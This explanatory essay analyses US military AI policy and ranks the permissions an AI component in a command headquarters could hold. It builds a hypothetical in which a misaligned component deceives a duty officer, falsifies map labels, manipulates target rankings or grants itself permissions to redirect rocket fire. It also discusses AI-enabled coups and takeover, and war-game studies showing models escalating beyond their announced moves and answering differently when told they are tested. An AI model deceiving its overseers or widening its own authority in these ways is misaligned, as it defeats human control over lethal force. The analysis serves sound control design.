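When an artillery battery loses contact with headquarters, its software may still be able to fire a rocket, turn a drone's camera or relabel a truck. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, has detailed rules for firing the rocket. It doesn't cover turning the camera if the drone is unarmed, and it covers relabeling the truck only if the software that does it is part of a weapon system.

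The directive dates from 2012, and the Pentagon reissued it in January 2023. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered another update within 90 days, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September 3 deadline, so parts of the 2023 text may be out of date.

### Which weapons count as autonomous?

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator." The system still counts as autonomous if an operator can watch and override it. A semi-autonomous system attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

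A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. The sleeping commander's rule covered missile launchers as a type, so it did not pick out a specific target group. If the software and an uncrewed rocket launcher together form one weapon system, that system looks autonomous under the directive. If the launcher has a crew, the classification is less clear, because a soldier fires the rocket but somebody or something else has identified the target.

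Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis written while the update was pending, describes another hard case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may search for the tanks one by one or whether a person would have to make a new decision first.

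Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on its settings as well as its abilities. Anduril markets its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission with an operator supervising. But according to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to make the final decision to attack. The drone is semi-autonomous when used that way.

Under the directive, the review such a weapon needs depends on the modes its makers and users intend. A weapon with both kinds of mode needs the stricter review for autonomous weapons, unless an exemption applies. Combatant commanders must also make sure that nobody modifies or uses a weapon in a way that requires the review without specific approval. If the operations officer's automatic setting for drone movements also let the new explosive drones choose their own targets, the command would probably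 be violating the directive, even though the officer was thinking only of unarmed drones.

### Who reviews them, and what is "appropriate" judgment?

An autonomous weapon needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development. It needs a second approval before it goes into use, from the same officials except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. A substantial change to the algorithms, the intended targets or the operating environment can require a new review. The deputy secretary can waive these requirements in urgent cases.

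Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review. Neither do supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or very large attacks. That exemption appears to cover the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis. Two more exemptions cover the defense of uncrewed vehicles and the use of certain non-lethal weapons against equipment.

Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's general standard, which is that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive does not define "appropriate." In 2016, US diplomats at the United Nations described the wording as deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the weapon and where it operates. The standard does not require a person to approve each attack. Before the directive's 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous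 Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy, and the revision did not add a human-in-the-loop requirement.

Some supporting rules are more specific. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. Its controls must clearly show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. The officer who ordered Patriot launchers to "ready" in 2003 did not realize that this would let them fire, and needed this information.

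The directive binds only the Defense Department and excludes cyber capabilities and mines. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized it for not applying to the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

### Is Maven a weapons system?

The directive can apply to software that only recommends. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to operators, or prioritize selected targets, as long as an operator chooses what to attack. But the directive excludes anything that is not a weapon system, and it uses a separate Pentagon dictionary's definition of that term. Whether the rules apply to MSS therefore depends on whether MSS is a weapon system under that definition.

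The Pentagon has long said that MSS is not a weapon. Palantir officials argue that clicking a button to send coordinates to a fighter jet is different from releasing a bomb. When Katrina Manson asked Gen. Christopher Donahue, a four-star Army commander, whether Maven was a weapons system, he answered, "Oh, absolutely." He expected that "all this stuff will become automated," according to Hvylya, a news site that summarized Manson's WIRED article.

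Emelia Probasco, a co-author of *Beyond Targeting*, agrees with Donahue. She is a former Navy fire control officer who once had authority to launch Tomahawk cruise missiles. She argues that soldiers who make lethal decisions through MSS "should be trained as if it were a weapons system."

Palantir's argument is strongest when the coordinates go to a pilot, who can question them and still has to release the bomb. It is much weaker if they go to an uncrewed launcher. One defense expert told Manson that the difference between sending coordinates and firing was "a distinction without a difference." That seems wrong for the jet, but it could be right for a launcher that fires as soon as it receives a mission.

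Other targeting experts thought that MSS should not count as a weapon but conceded that it "has unofficially been used for targeting." The Pentagon has publicly demonstrated MSS as a way to prepare strikes, so "unofficially" seems an odd description.

If the Pentagon classified MSS as a semi-autonomous weapon system, the senior officials still wouldn't have to review it. But the software would have to go through realistic trials, including against an enemy trying to deceive it, and lawyers would have to review it as a weapon. After later changes, testers would have to check that its critical safety features still worked. Those checks would be difficult on a platform where staff build their own agents and the Pentagon can replace one company's language model with another's.

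The services would also have to certify that operators had learned how the system works and where it fails. Operators of older automated weapons spent weeks in dedicated schools before they could use the controls. MSS had no formal training program when Manson was reporting. The Army began adding the platform to its training in March 2026, and the planned operator course lasts eight hours.

Two weeks of training for all 100,000 MSS users would take about 4,000 years of working time. Many of those users, such as Marines who only file situation reports, never handle a target. A less time-consuming rule would require the longer training only for people who can approve targets or build tools that recommend them.

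A new classification would not necessarily change what commanders see. If an agent in the Agent Network found 40 possible targets and showed a commander three, this could count as "cuing potential targets to operators," which the directive allows a semi-autonomous system to do. The directive calls for data sources that the relevant staff can audit, but it does not specifically require the software to show the other 37 targets.

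### Cameras, labels and read access

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, autonomous or not, so an AI component needs no approval under it to send an unarmed drone to look at a truck. If the drone carries a missile, the directive covers it. For unarmed drones, the headquarters' own rules probably matter most, such as those on which officer may divert a sensor from another unit's task.

The directive barely addresses permission to write to the fused picture unless the component is part of a weapon. The Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, are broader and refer to the department's "AI capabilities" in general. The "traceable" principle calls for data sources and methods that people can audit, and the "governable" principle calls for the ability to shut off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Both would help with a detector that kept labeling buses as missile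 launchers. But the principles set no maximum error rate and don't specify which labels an administrator should let a component change.

Trump's memorandum covers every permission, including read access, because it requires all AI that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable." Controllability is the ability to monitor and correct a system, and steerability is the ability to shape its "internal behavior" so that it pursues given objectives. The steerability requirement comes close to a rule against AI with aims of its own. The memorandum doesn't explain how anyone would show that a model meets this standard. It ordered officials to submit standard testing methods within 120 days, by October 3, and to issue a wider policy on AI in national security systems by September 3.

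The memorandum also defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals" who exercise authority. An AI component therefore cannot be part of it, even if its software permissions let it send orders.

Wood and colleagues argue that policymakers should regulate particular types of system instead of "AI" as a whole, because intelligence software, target recommendation and autonomous weapons raise different problems. The memorandum's broad rule doesn't help an administrator distinguish between systems when setting permissions, because "controllable" applies equally to a chatbot that summarizes supply reports and an agent that ranks targets.

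Planning agents also fit poorly into the directive's categories. Just Security reports that the company Scale AI promotes agents able to "plan, test, and execute" multi-step actions, and finds it unclear where they belong. It suggests that in future most of the autonomy may lie outside the weapon. A missile that flies to fixed coordinates could be the simplest part of a system in which agents find the target, choose the missile and prepare the order.

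### What Congress has passed and proposed

Congress sets much of US military policy through a yearly defense authorization act. The act for fiscal year 2026 became law on December 18, 2025, and AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* describes it as the most comprehensive one so far on AI. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Pentagon must study the effects of putting much more advanced AI into its networks, including the effects on operational commands. The study is supposed to recommend guardrails that keep "appropriate human decision-making," but it doesn't itself restrict any permission.

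The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the fiscal year 2027 bill on June 10, 2026. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that this version would put the directive's review process into law and spell out what human judgment requires. The committee also largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

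| Proposed rule | Permission it would mainly affect |
|---|---|
| Operators can supervise the system, stop it and take manual control | Tasking automatically |
| The system keeps records of the data and logic behind target selection | Recommending, and writing labels that lead to a target |
| No use of AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Tasking nuclear weapons |
| A central repository collects failures and near misses | None directly, though the reports could show which permissions to tighten |

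The records of target selection could fill a gap in the directive. If they included targets that the software considered and left out, a commander or an investigator could check the ranking. But the rule might not apply to MSS. PolicyRisk, which tracks bills, describes the Senate bill's testing and oversight rules as applying to autonomy and AI "in weapons," so the dispute over what counts as a weapon could recur.

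The nuclear ban also does not cover recommendations. Software could still suggest nuclear targets, and Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a separate bill to forbid this. The ban's wording would not clearly cover a warning system that mistakenly showed incoming missiles either, because the system would not decide to launch, though a president might do so in response.

Another Senate bill from 2026 deals more directly with AI that acts against its users' wishes. It lists "deceptive behavior" and "unauthorized autonomous action" among the model behaviors that should concern the Pentagon. The bill would matter for a component with any permission, because even a read-only agent can give an analyst a misleading answer.

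None of these proposals was law by late July. The House passed its defense bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, and most Democrats opposed it because of the war with Iran. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier for the same reason. House Republicans had arranged to attach the bill to a disputed measure on voter identification, so its prospects depended on much more than its AI rules.

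### Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It would put the services' scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. The command is supposed to begin operating by October 1, 2027, and the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by January 7.

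A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress. But according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, a planning memo of November 30 notes that if no legislation comes, Secretary Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary." The command could then start work with the powers he already has and may delegate.

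Its approved mission is to work with industry to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems. The mission statement doesn't address who approves the systems' attacks. Under the 2023 directive, the new commander, like other combatant commanders, would have to use autonomous weapons only as the reviewers had approved.

The Senate committee has its own plan for a robotics command. A committee staffer told Breaking Defense (2026) that members thought warfare was changing so quickly that it needed "some measure of centralization." According to PolicyRisk, the officer in charge of this command would lead the operational testing of robots and other autonomous systems, and could buy small numbers of them to test, with no contract above $20 million.

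A single test authority could compare drones across the services and find faults that one service had missed. But the same officer would be responsible for getting drones to the forces and for running tests that might delay them. The Pentagon's independent testing office could act as a check, and the Senate bill would make it responsible for ensuring that the weapons work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

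### Contract limits and the companies that supply AI

AI companies can also restrict how the military uses their models. In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons, among other issues. Anthropic refused to drop its limit on that use, and the Pentagon prepared to move its classified work to other companies' models.

That limit affects only one of the five permission settings, tasking automatically, and only for weapons. Claude could still read the fused picture, summarize it, help rank targets and fill in a strike order for an officer to confirm. The limit would not have prevented Claude's reported work on targets in the Iran war, as long as people chose what to attack.

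Even the narrow limit depends on how "fully autonomous" is defined. A Patriot battery in automatic mode is autonomous under the directive, even though a person supervises it. A company and the Pentagon could disagree over whether it is "fully" autonomous. A clause that named the permission would be clearer. For example, it could forbid the model from creating any strike task that a person has not confirmed, or require the software to log every target the model ranks.

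The June memorandum restricts suppliers' control of AI components but doesn't limit the components' own permissions. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means," that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. A company also can't significantly change the system without the government's knowledge and approval. These requirements apply to whichever company replaces Anthropic.

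Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, including subcontractors. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads the requirement as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. But the memorandum's wording concerns a company's "capability to prevent use" and a repeated pattern of conduct, so a company that asked for a limit during negotiations and then accepted a refusal might not violate it.

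The government has good reason to want this control, because a commander can't plan around software that a supplier might switch off during a battle. The rule on changes could also stop an attacker inside the company from secretly altering a model. Critics think the memorandum gives up too much. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), says it pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

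The company that trained an AI model may be the first to discover a dangerous flaw in it, but under the rule it would need the government's approval before making a significant repair and could not shut the model down by itself. The Pentagon would need people who could understand the company's warning and act on it quickly.

### Rules beyond the United States

International talks have concentrated on autonomous weapons, which countries have discussed under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade. A group of government experts was still negotiating a draft text in 2025. The UN had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026. Disagreement over definitions is one reason the talks have not reached that goal, according to Just Security. A treaty limited to weapons that select and attack targets by themselves would probably not cover target recommendations.

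NATO's targeting doctrine is more relevant to recommendations because it covers how staff prepare an attack as well as the weapon used. Under Italy's reservation to the doctrine, a headquarters would have to positively identify a short-notice target before asking software to match a missile to it. It would still have to decide whether an analyst's single click on a detector's label was enough to identify the target.

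## Which permission gives real authority over forces?

Neither a detector nor the analyst who confirms its label with one click has the legal right to order an attack, but either may determine where the rockets land. Legal categories are a poor guide to effective authority because most of them depend on whether the software is part of a weapon. A more direct test is whether the force would have acted differently without the component's output.

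Suppose planning software recommends the northern road for a convoy of 40 trucks, and the convoy takes it. The recommendation changed the route only if the officer in charge would otherwise have sent the convoy south. A headquarters can't rerun a battle to find out, but it can estimate the software's influence in an exercise by giving the same problem to two staffs, one with the software's output and one without.

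The test can miss components that duplicate each other. If two copies of a detector both label a bus as a missile launcher, removing either one changes nothing, because the staff still see the other's label, but removing both would save the bus. A headquarters that runs the same language model in several agents would therefore need to test them as a group.

The test also counts accidents. A faulty detector that labels trees as tanks can send half a brigade the wrong way without steering it anywhere in particular. For a component with aims of its own, it matters more how reliably it can bring about one chosen result. Four questions help to estimate that:

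- How many units does the output reach? An order to a camera reaches one drone, while a label reaches everyone who shares the picture.
- Must a person still act before anything happens? If so, that person needs enough time and information to say no.
- Can anyone refuse or recall the action in time? A drone with an hour left to fly allows second thoughts, and a rocket doesn't.
- Who can revoke the permission? An administrator may need only seconds, but somebody has to notice the problem first.

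### An order needs a receiver

On the simplest view, only task permission gives a component real authority, because an order has a named recipient who must carry it out or refuse it, while a label or ranking has no recipient and anyone may ignore it. The Pentagon uses a similar argument to defend the Agent Network, pointing out that the network does not select or strike targets by itself.

An order also changes what happens by default, which is a good reason to guard task permission closely. A recommendation doesn't move the force until an officer acts on it, but a battery that does nothing about an order is disobeying it.

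The other permissions can also give authority. The detector that labeled an air-defense launcher a "cargo truck" could not task anything, but its error sent helicopters directly over the launcher. Some task permissions, meanwhile, are trivial. A component that can only turn one camera has less effect on a battle than one that ranks targets for a whole corps.

### Recommendations at high speed

Recommend permission may be enough to give an AI real authority over forces when decisions have to be quick. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) warns that officials might come to follow an AI's advice with little thought, "effectively leaving the agent in charge of decision-making."

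The same component, with the same permission setting, can have very different authority in two headquarters. If staff plan strikes over 72 hours, weaponeers, lawyers and planners all handle a recommendation before it becomes an order. The first item on the list may well become the target in a headquarters where one officer has six minutes per target.

A component can also reduce the time an officer has for each target by making more recommendations. If it tripled them, the officer with six minutes per target would have two. A limit on recommendations per hour would prevent this, but during a large attack it could also hold back a recommendation about a real target.

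A faster recommendation does not give an officer authority over more forces, though. An Army officer still can't order a submarine to fire, however quickly the software recommends it.

### The picture behind every choice

The argument for ranking permission to write to the operational picture first is that every later choice depends on that picture. Wood and colleagues describe decision-support software as building a picture from scattered data, then generating and ranking options that fit it. An officer who checks a recommendation against the picture is therefore relying on whoever wrote it.

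Labels can also trigger other software. Wood and colleagues report Palantir's claim that MetaConstellation, its product for combining data from satellites and other sensors, automatically notifies users when the data match a rule they have set. A component that labels the data and has access to the rule could control when an officer is notified.

Permission to write to the shared operational picture influences the most units but gives only loose control over them. A component that labels a truck "hostile" can't decide whether officers strike it, take a closer look or go around it. Other sensors, radio reports and soldiers with binoculars may also contradict the label.

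An AI with this permission can prevent an attack much more easily than it can cause one. If it labels a launcher as a cargo truck on the map, nobody will fire at the launcher until somebody looks again. A false label gets a particular bus attacked only if it passes the check on the target's identity and a commander then chooses the bus over every other target on the list.

### The right to grant permissions

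Whoever grants permissions can change the answers to all four questions. An administrator can extend a component's reach from one battalion to a corps, remove an approval step, or take away an officer's right to cancel a mission.

After an administrator changes a permission, a person or component still has to use it before any launcher moves. A drone that can only investigate can't carry out a strike under any permission. A commander can also overrule the administrator by telling units to take orders only by radio.

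The right to grant permissions matters more over weeks than over minutes. A headquarters can revoke any other permission when it catches a component misusing it, but a component that could grant permissions could restore any it lost, or give the same rights to a second agent under another name.

### One component in a corps headquarters

Suppose an army corps plans to send a brigade across a river at 5 a.m. At 4 a.m., its rocket battalion is due to fire at an enemy artillery battery in a wood, which could otherwise shell the crossing. A misaligned component in the corps headquarters aims to redirect that fire to a fuel depot 30 kilometers to the south. An enemy may have tampered with the component, or its training may have taught it to overvalue fuel. The depot is already on the target list, so an attack on it would not look strange.

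With read permission, the component knows the plan but can't change it. If the duty officer asks about the battery, the component can truthfully answer that no sensor has seen it since 9 p.m. and omit that no sensor has looked. Before the battalion fires on the depot, the officer still has to drop the battery from the plan, choose the depot from all the other targets, and persuade colleagues whose maps still show the battery. Anyone could stop this by asking when a drone last flew over the wood.

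A component with permission to write to the picture can mark the battery as destroyed. This shifts fire to the depot only if no analyst corrects the label, no drone passing over the wood shows the battery intact, the staff choose the depot in place of the battery, and the battalion fires. An analyst could stop this by opening the latest image, and a lookout at the river could stop it by radio if the battery fired during the night.

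With recommend permission, the component can put the depot at the top of the list and add a plausible reason, such as fuel trucks leaving at dawn. For the depot to be struck, the duty officer must accept the recommendation, the staff who prepare the fire mission must go along with the change even though the battery is still on their maps, and the battalion must fire. The duty officer could stop the strike, and so could anyone on the staff who asked what would protect the crossing.

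Some officers would like software to take over the staff's part. In the Belfer Center's *AI's New Frontier in War Planning*, Rich Farnell and Kira Coffey, two national security fellows at Harvard, propose that AI agents help set priorities on the joint target list and also produce and distribute the orders that follow. They expect this to save hundreds of hours of staff work in each planning cycle, but it would also remove people who might have noticed that the battery was still there.

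With permission to task after confirmation, the component writes the fire mission itself. It could keep the battery's name in the title but enter the depot's coordinates. The battalion would fire on the depot only if the duty officer confirmed the mission without comparing the two and the battalion then carried it out. Either the duty officer or the battalion's own staff could stop this by plotting the coordinates on the map.

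If the component has permission to task automatically, it sends the mission at 3:59 a.m., and only the battalion can still stop it. The headquarters could call the battalion, but someone at headquarters would have to notice the change within a minute.

The table shows how often the component would succeed if each step had a 70 percent chance of producing the outcome it needs. The 70 percent is invented, and the chance would vary between real steps, but the figures show how quickly extra human steps reduce the component's control over a particular shot.

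| Permission | Steps that must go the component's way | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Read | 5 | 17 percent |
| Write to the picture | 4 | 24 percent |
| Recommend | 3 | 34 percent |
| Task after confirmation | 2 | 49 percent |
| Task automatically | 1 | 70 percent |

The ranking would change if the component aimed only to protect the battery, because it would not matter what the rockets hit instead. The component would succeed if a false "destroyed" label went uncorrected and the staff dropped the battery as a target. The chance of both is 49 percent, the same as its chance of success if it wrote an order for the duty officer to confirm.

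Combining permissions would also raise the chances that an officer accepts the component's recommendation. A careful duty officer checks a recommendation against the map, but a component that can also edit the map could make the two agree.

The component could use the right to grant permissions to move from the top row of the table to the bottom with one change. Another administrator might see the change in the log, but perhaps not before 4 a.m. So automatic tasking gives the most control over a single shot, while the right to grant permissions gives the most over what the component can do next month. Permission to write to the picture gives nearly as much control as tasking only when the aim is to get people to leave something alone.

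### Crews who refuse

In every row of the table, the battalion's soldiers still have to load the rockets, fuel the trucks and press the button to fire. If they refuse, the component has no authority over them, however broad its permissions are.

Soldiers sometimes refuse orders. On December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to seize the opposition-controlled National Assembly. Prosecutors say he ordered them to break in and open fire if necessary. Civilians and legislators stood in the way, and one young legislator grabbed the barrel of a soldier's rifle. Special forces soldiers then withdrew, some leaving their weapons behind and bowing in apology, according to *Obedience to Civilian Authority Is Dangerous Too* (Parsons, 2025).

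As the elected president, Yoon had far more authority than any software component. Parsons notes that ordinary soldiers could not have known that night that his declaration failed to meet the legal requirements. He still could not make them continue. A component that had taken over the entire tasking system would also have needed those soldiers to obey.

But those soldiers could see that they were facing unarmed citizens outside their own parliament, while the rocket battalion sees only a set of coordinates. The depot is a lawful target, and units change targets all the time, so even a soldier who would never fire on a parliament has no reason to hesitate. Parsons argues that soldiers should refuse some orders that aren't plainly illegal, but only in extraordinary cases such as an attack on the democratic order, and moving fire from a battery to a depot is far from extraordinary.

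Crews therefore guard well against outrageous orders but poorly against mistakes that look ordinary. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 could also have refused to fire, but the software had identified the aircraft as an incoming missile.

Training could improve this a little. If each fire mission included its reason, such as "protect the river crossing," the battalion could ask why it was firing at a depot 30 kilometers away. The component might write a false reason, but then it would have to fool the battalion as well as the duty officer.

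### Forces with fewer people in them

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that human refusal could stop being a safeguard. People who seize a country by force have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. If AI systems could do those jobs, a small group might no longer need them. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns about leaders who have AI systems built to obey them personally, and about insiders who secretly make systems that others will use loyal to themselves. A component with a secret loyalty could behave just like the misaligned one in the corps headquarters.

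Relying on people also limits how many units one commander can direct. A guest on a podcast by Luisa Rodriguez pointed out that no commander could give individual orders to 10,000 soldiers, while robots could coordinate in other ways. If every leader directs ten people, a force of 10,000 needs 1,111 leaders, each of whom can question an order or pass it on slowly. Software that sends 10,000 tasks directly doesn't need those leaders.

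Uncrewed weapons can also be harder to recall. In September 2026, Gen. Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described small drones in Ukraine that use AI vision to keep flying toward their targets after jamming cuts their links (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be 'hunted'*). The AI lets the drone continue despite the jamming, but with the link cut, an operator who realizes the target is wrong can't call it back.

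Uncrewed forces still need people on the ground or at sea. In June 2026, an autonomous boat recovered two Army helicopter pilots who had gone down near Oman. Caine credited sailors and other service members "on watch floors at piers" who managed the network of uncrewed systems and used AI to make sense of its data.

People who fuel, load and repair drones can refuse to do so, but they usually do this work before they know how the drones will be used. Suppose 40 drones take off at noon with four hours of fuel, and at 1 p.m. their ground crew learns that they are attacking the wrong town. The crew can stop the drones from flying again, but the drones still have three hours of fuel left. One-way attack drones never need a second launch. The crew's refusal does more to limit how long a misused force can fight than to stop it from starting.

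For now, most US forces have people in them. Caine put the force at 2.8 million. A component would need the cooperation of a great many people to control a war or a country, but far fewer to redirect one rocket launcher. If the corps had uncrewed launchers like the HIMARS version that Lockheed Martin has tested, the chance in the table's last row would rise from 70 percent to nearly 100 percent, unless someone on the battalion's staff still had to approve each mission.

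Replies to Davidson and colleagues have mostly discussed how such a coup would relate to a takeover by AI itself. According to one, a coup would make an AI takeover much easier, because the plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power and could not easily use people to check them. AI systems that seized a country and handed it to the person who had asked for it would have been well aligned with that person, so better alignment would not prevent this kind of coup unless it also led the systems to refuse.

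Another reply warns that leaders could use the danger as an excuse to put their own allies in charge of supervising AI companies. The military version would be a struggle over who may grant permissions. Requiring two administrators from different parts of the command to approve any new automatic tasking would make it harder for one faction to win, but it would also slow changes that a unit might need urgently.

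### How language models behave in war games

How a component would use authority over forces depends partly on what it chooses when force is an option. Researchers have studied such choices by having language models play national leaders in simulated crises. In experiments by Rivera and colleagues, eight fictional countries, all run by the same model, interacted over 14 simulated days. Each day, they chose from 27 actions ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack.

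All five models escalated early on, including in a scenario that began without a conflict, and none showed a statistically significant decline in escalation by the end. GPT-4 and Claude 2 took no nuclear action in any of the reported runs, but about 7 percent of the actions by GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training, were nuclear. All of these models are now several generations old.

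*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer language models in 21 games between two nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against each other and against copies of themselves. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended move and then privately chose its actual one. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. The models had eight ways to make concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and never chose any of them. When they stepped back, they only reduced the level of violence.

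GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A headquarters that tested such a model only in exercises without deadlines might not see how it behaved when time was running out.

Payne also found that some models' actions differed from their announcements. Claude Sonnet 4's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle and high levels they went further than announced in 60 to 70 percent of cases. This matters for permissions because staff may extend them after a component has behaved well in minor tasks, as with the 900 drone movements.

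### Why the games are weak evidence

Under Payne's rules, the side that escalated further on a turn gained territory, so a model that tried to win had a reason to keep escalating. The simulation also added random accidents that made some actions more extreme than the model had chosen. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars came from these accidents, and one came from a model's own choice.

The length of the games also makes the 95 percent figure look higher than it otherwise would. An average game lasted about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision independently had a 10 percent chance of nuclear use, about 96 percent of games would include it. Decisions in a crisis are not independent, but even a model that usually avoids nuclear use can produce a very high figure over a long game.

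Rates are lower in tests of single decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model, and most of these were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, but it was also the model that most often chose not to escalate.

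The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times with the options in a different order, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. A headquarters that ran a scenario only once could easily mistake a chance answer for a consistent tendency. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

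Models also answer differently when the prompt says they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. Adding one sentence saying that the model was "tested for alignment with human values" lowered every model's score and reduced the average to 7.3.

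The sentence also changed which factor had the most weight in the models' decisions. The probability of success was the most important factor for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while the number of civilian victims was the most important for 12 with it. This was mainly because success and public support had less weight, as the weight of civilian victims showed no clear overall increase. Chupilkin does not treat the results as proof of deception, and warns that even the low scores don't show that the models are safe for military use.

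Ankit Panda, who studies nuclear escalation, and Andrew Reddie, a wargaming expert, doubt that such games reveal much about how people would fight a nuclear war. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they point out that the games provide data on language models. They suspect that the models escalate partly because of the text they were trained on. Classic works on nuclear strategy are full of threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early.

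Someone choosing an AI component needs data on language models, but the models in these games play presidents. A component in a headquarters labels trucks, ranks targets or fills in fire missions. It works with different instructions and tools, and other people and programs handle its output. Whether a model answers aggressively or peacefully in a simulated nuclear crisis therefore doesn't show whether it would mislabel a battery. Rivera and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that there was no reliable way to predict from tests how such agents would act in complex real situations.

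A headquarters could get better evidence by running the river-crossing case in its own command software, with the component's real permissions and every order going to a simulated battalion. It could run the case many times under each condition, with and without a deadline and with and without any hint that it was a test, and count how often the rockets went to the depot.
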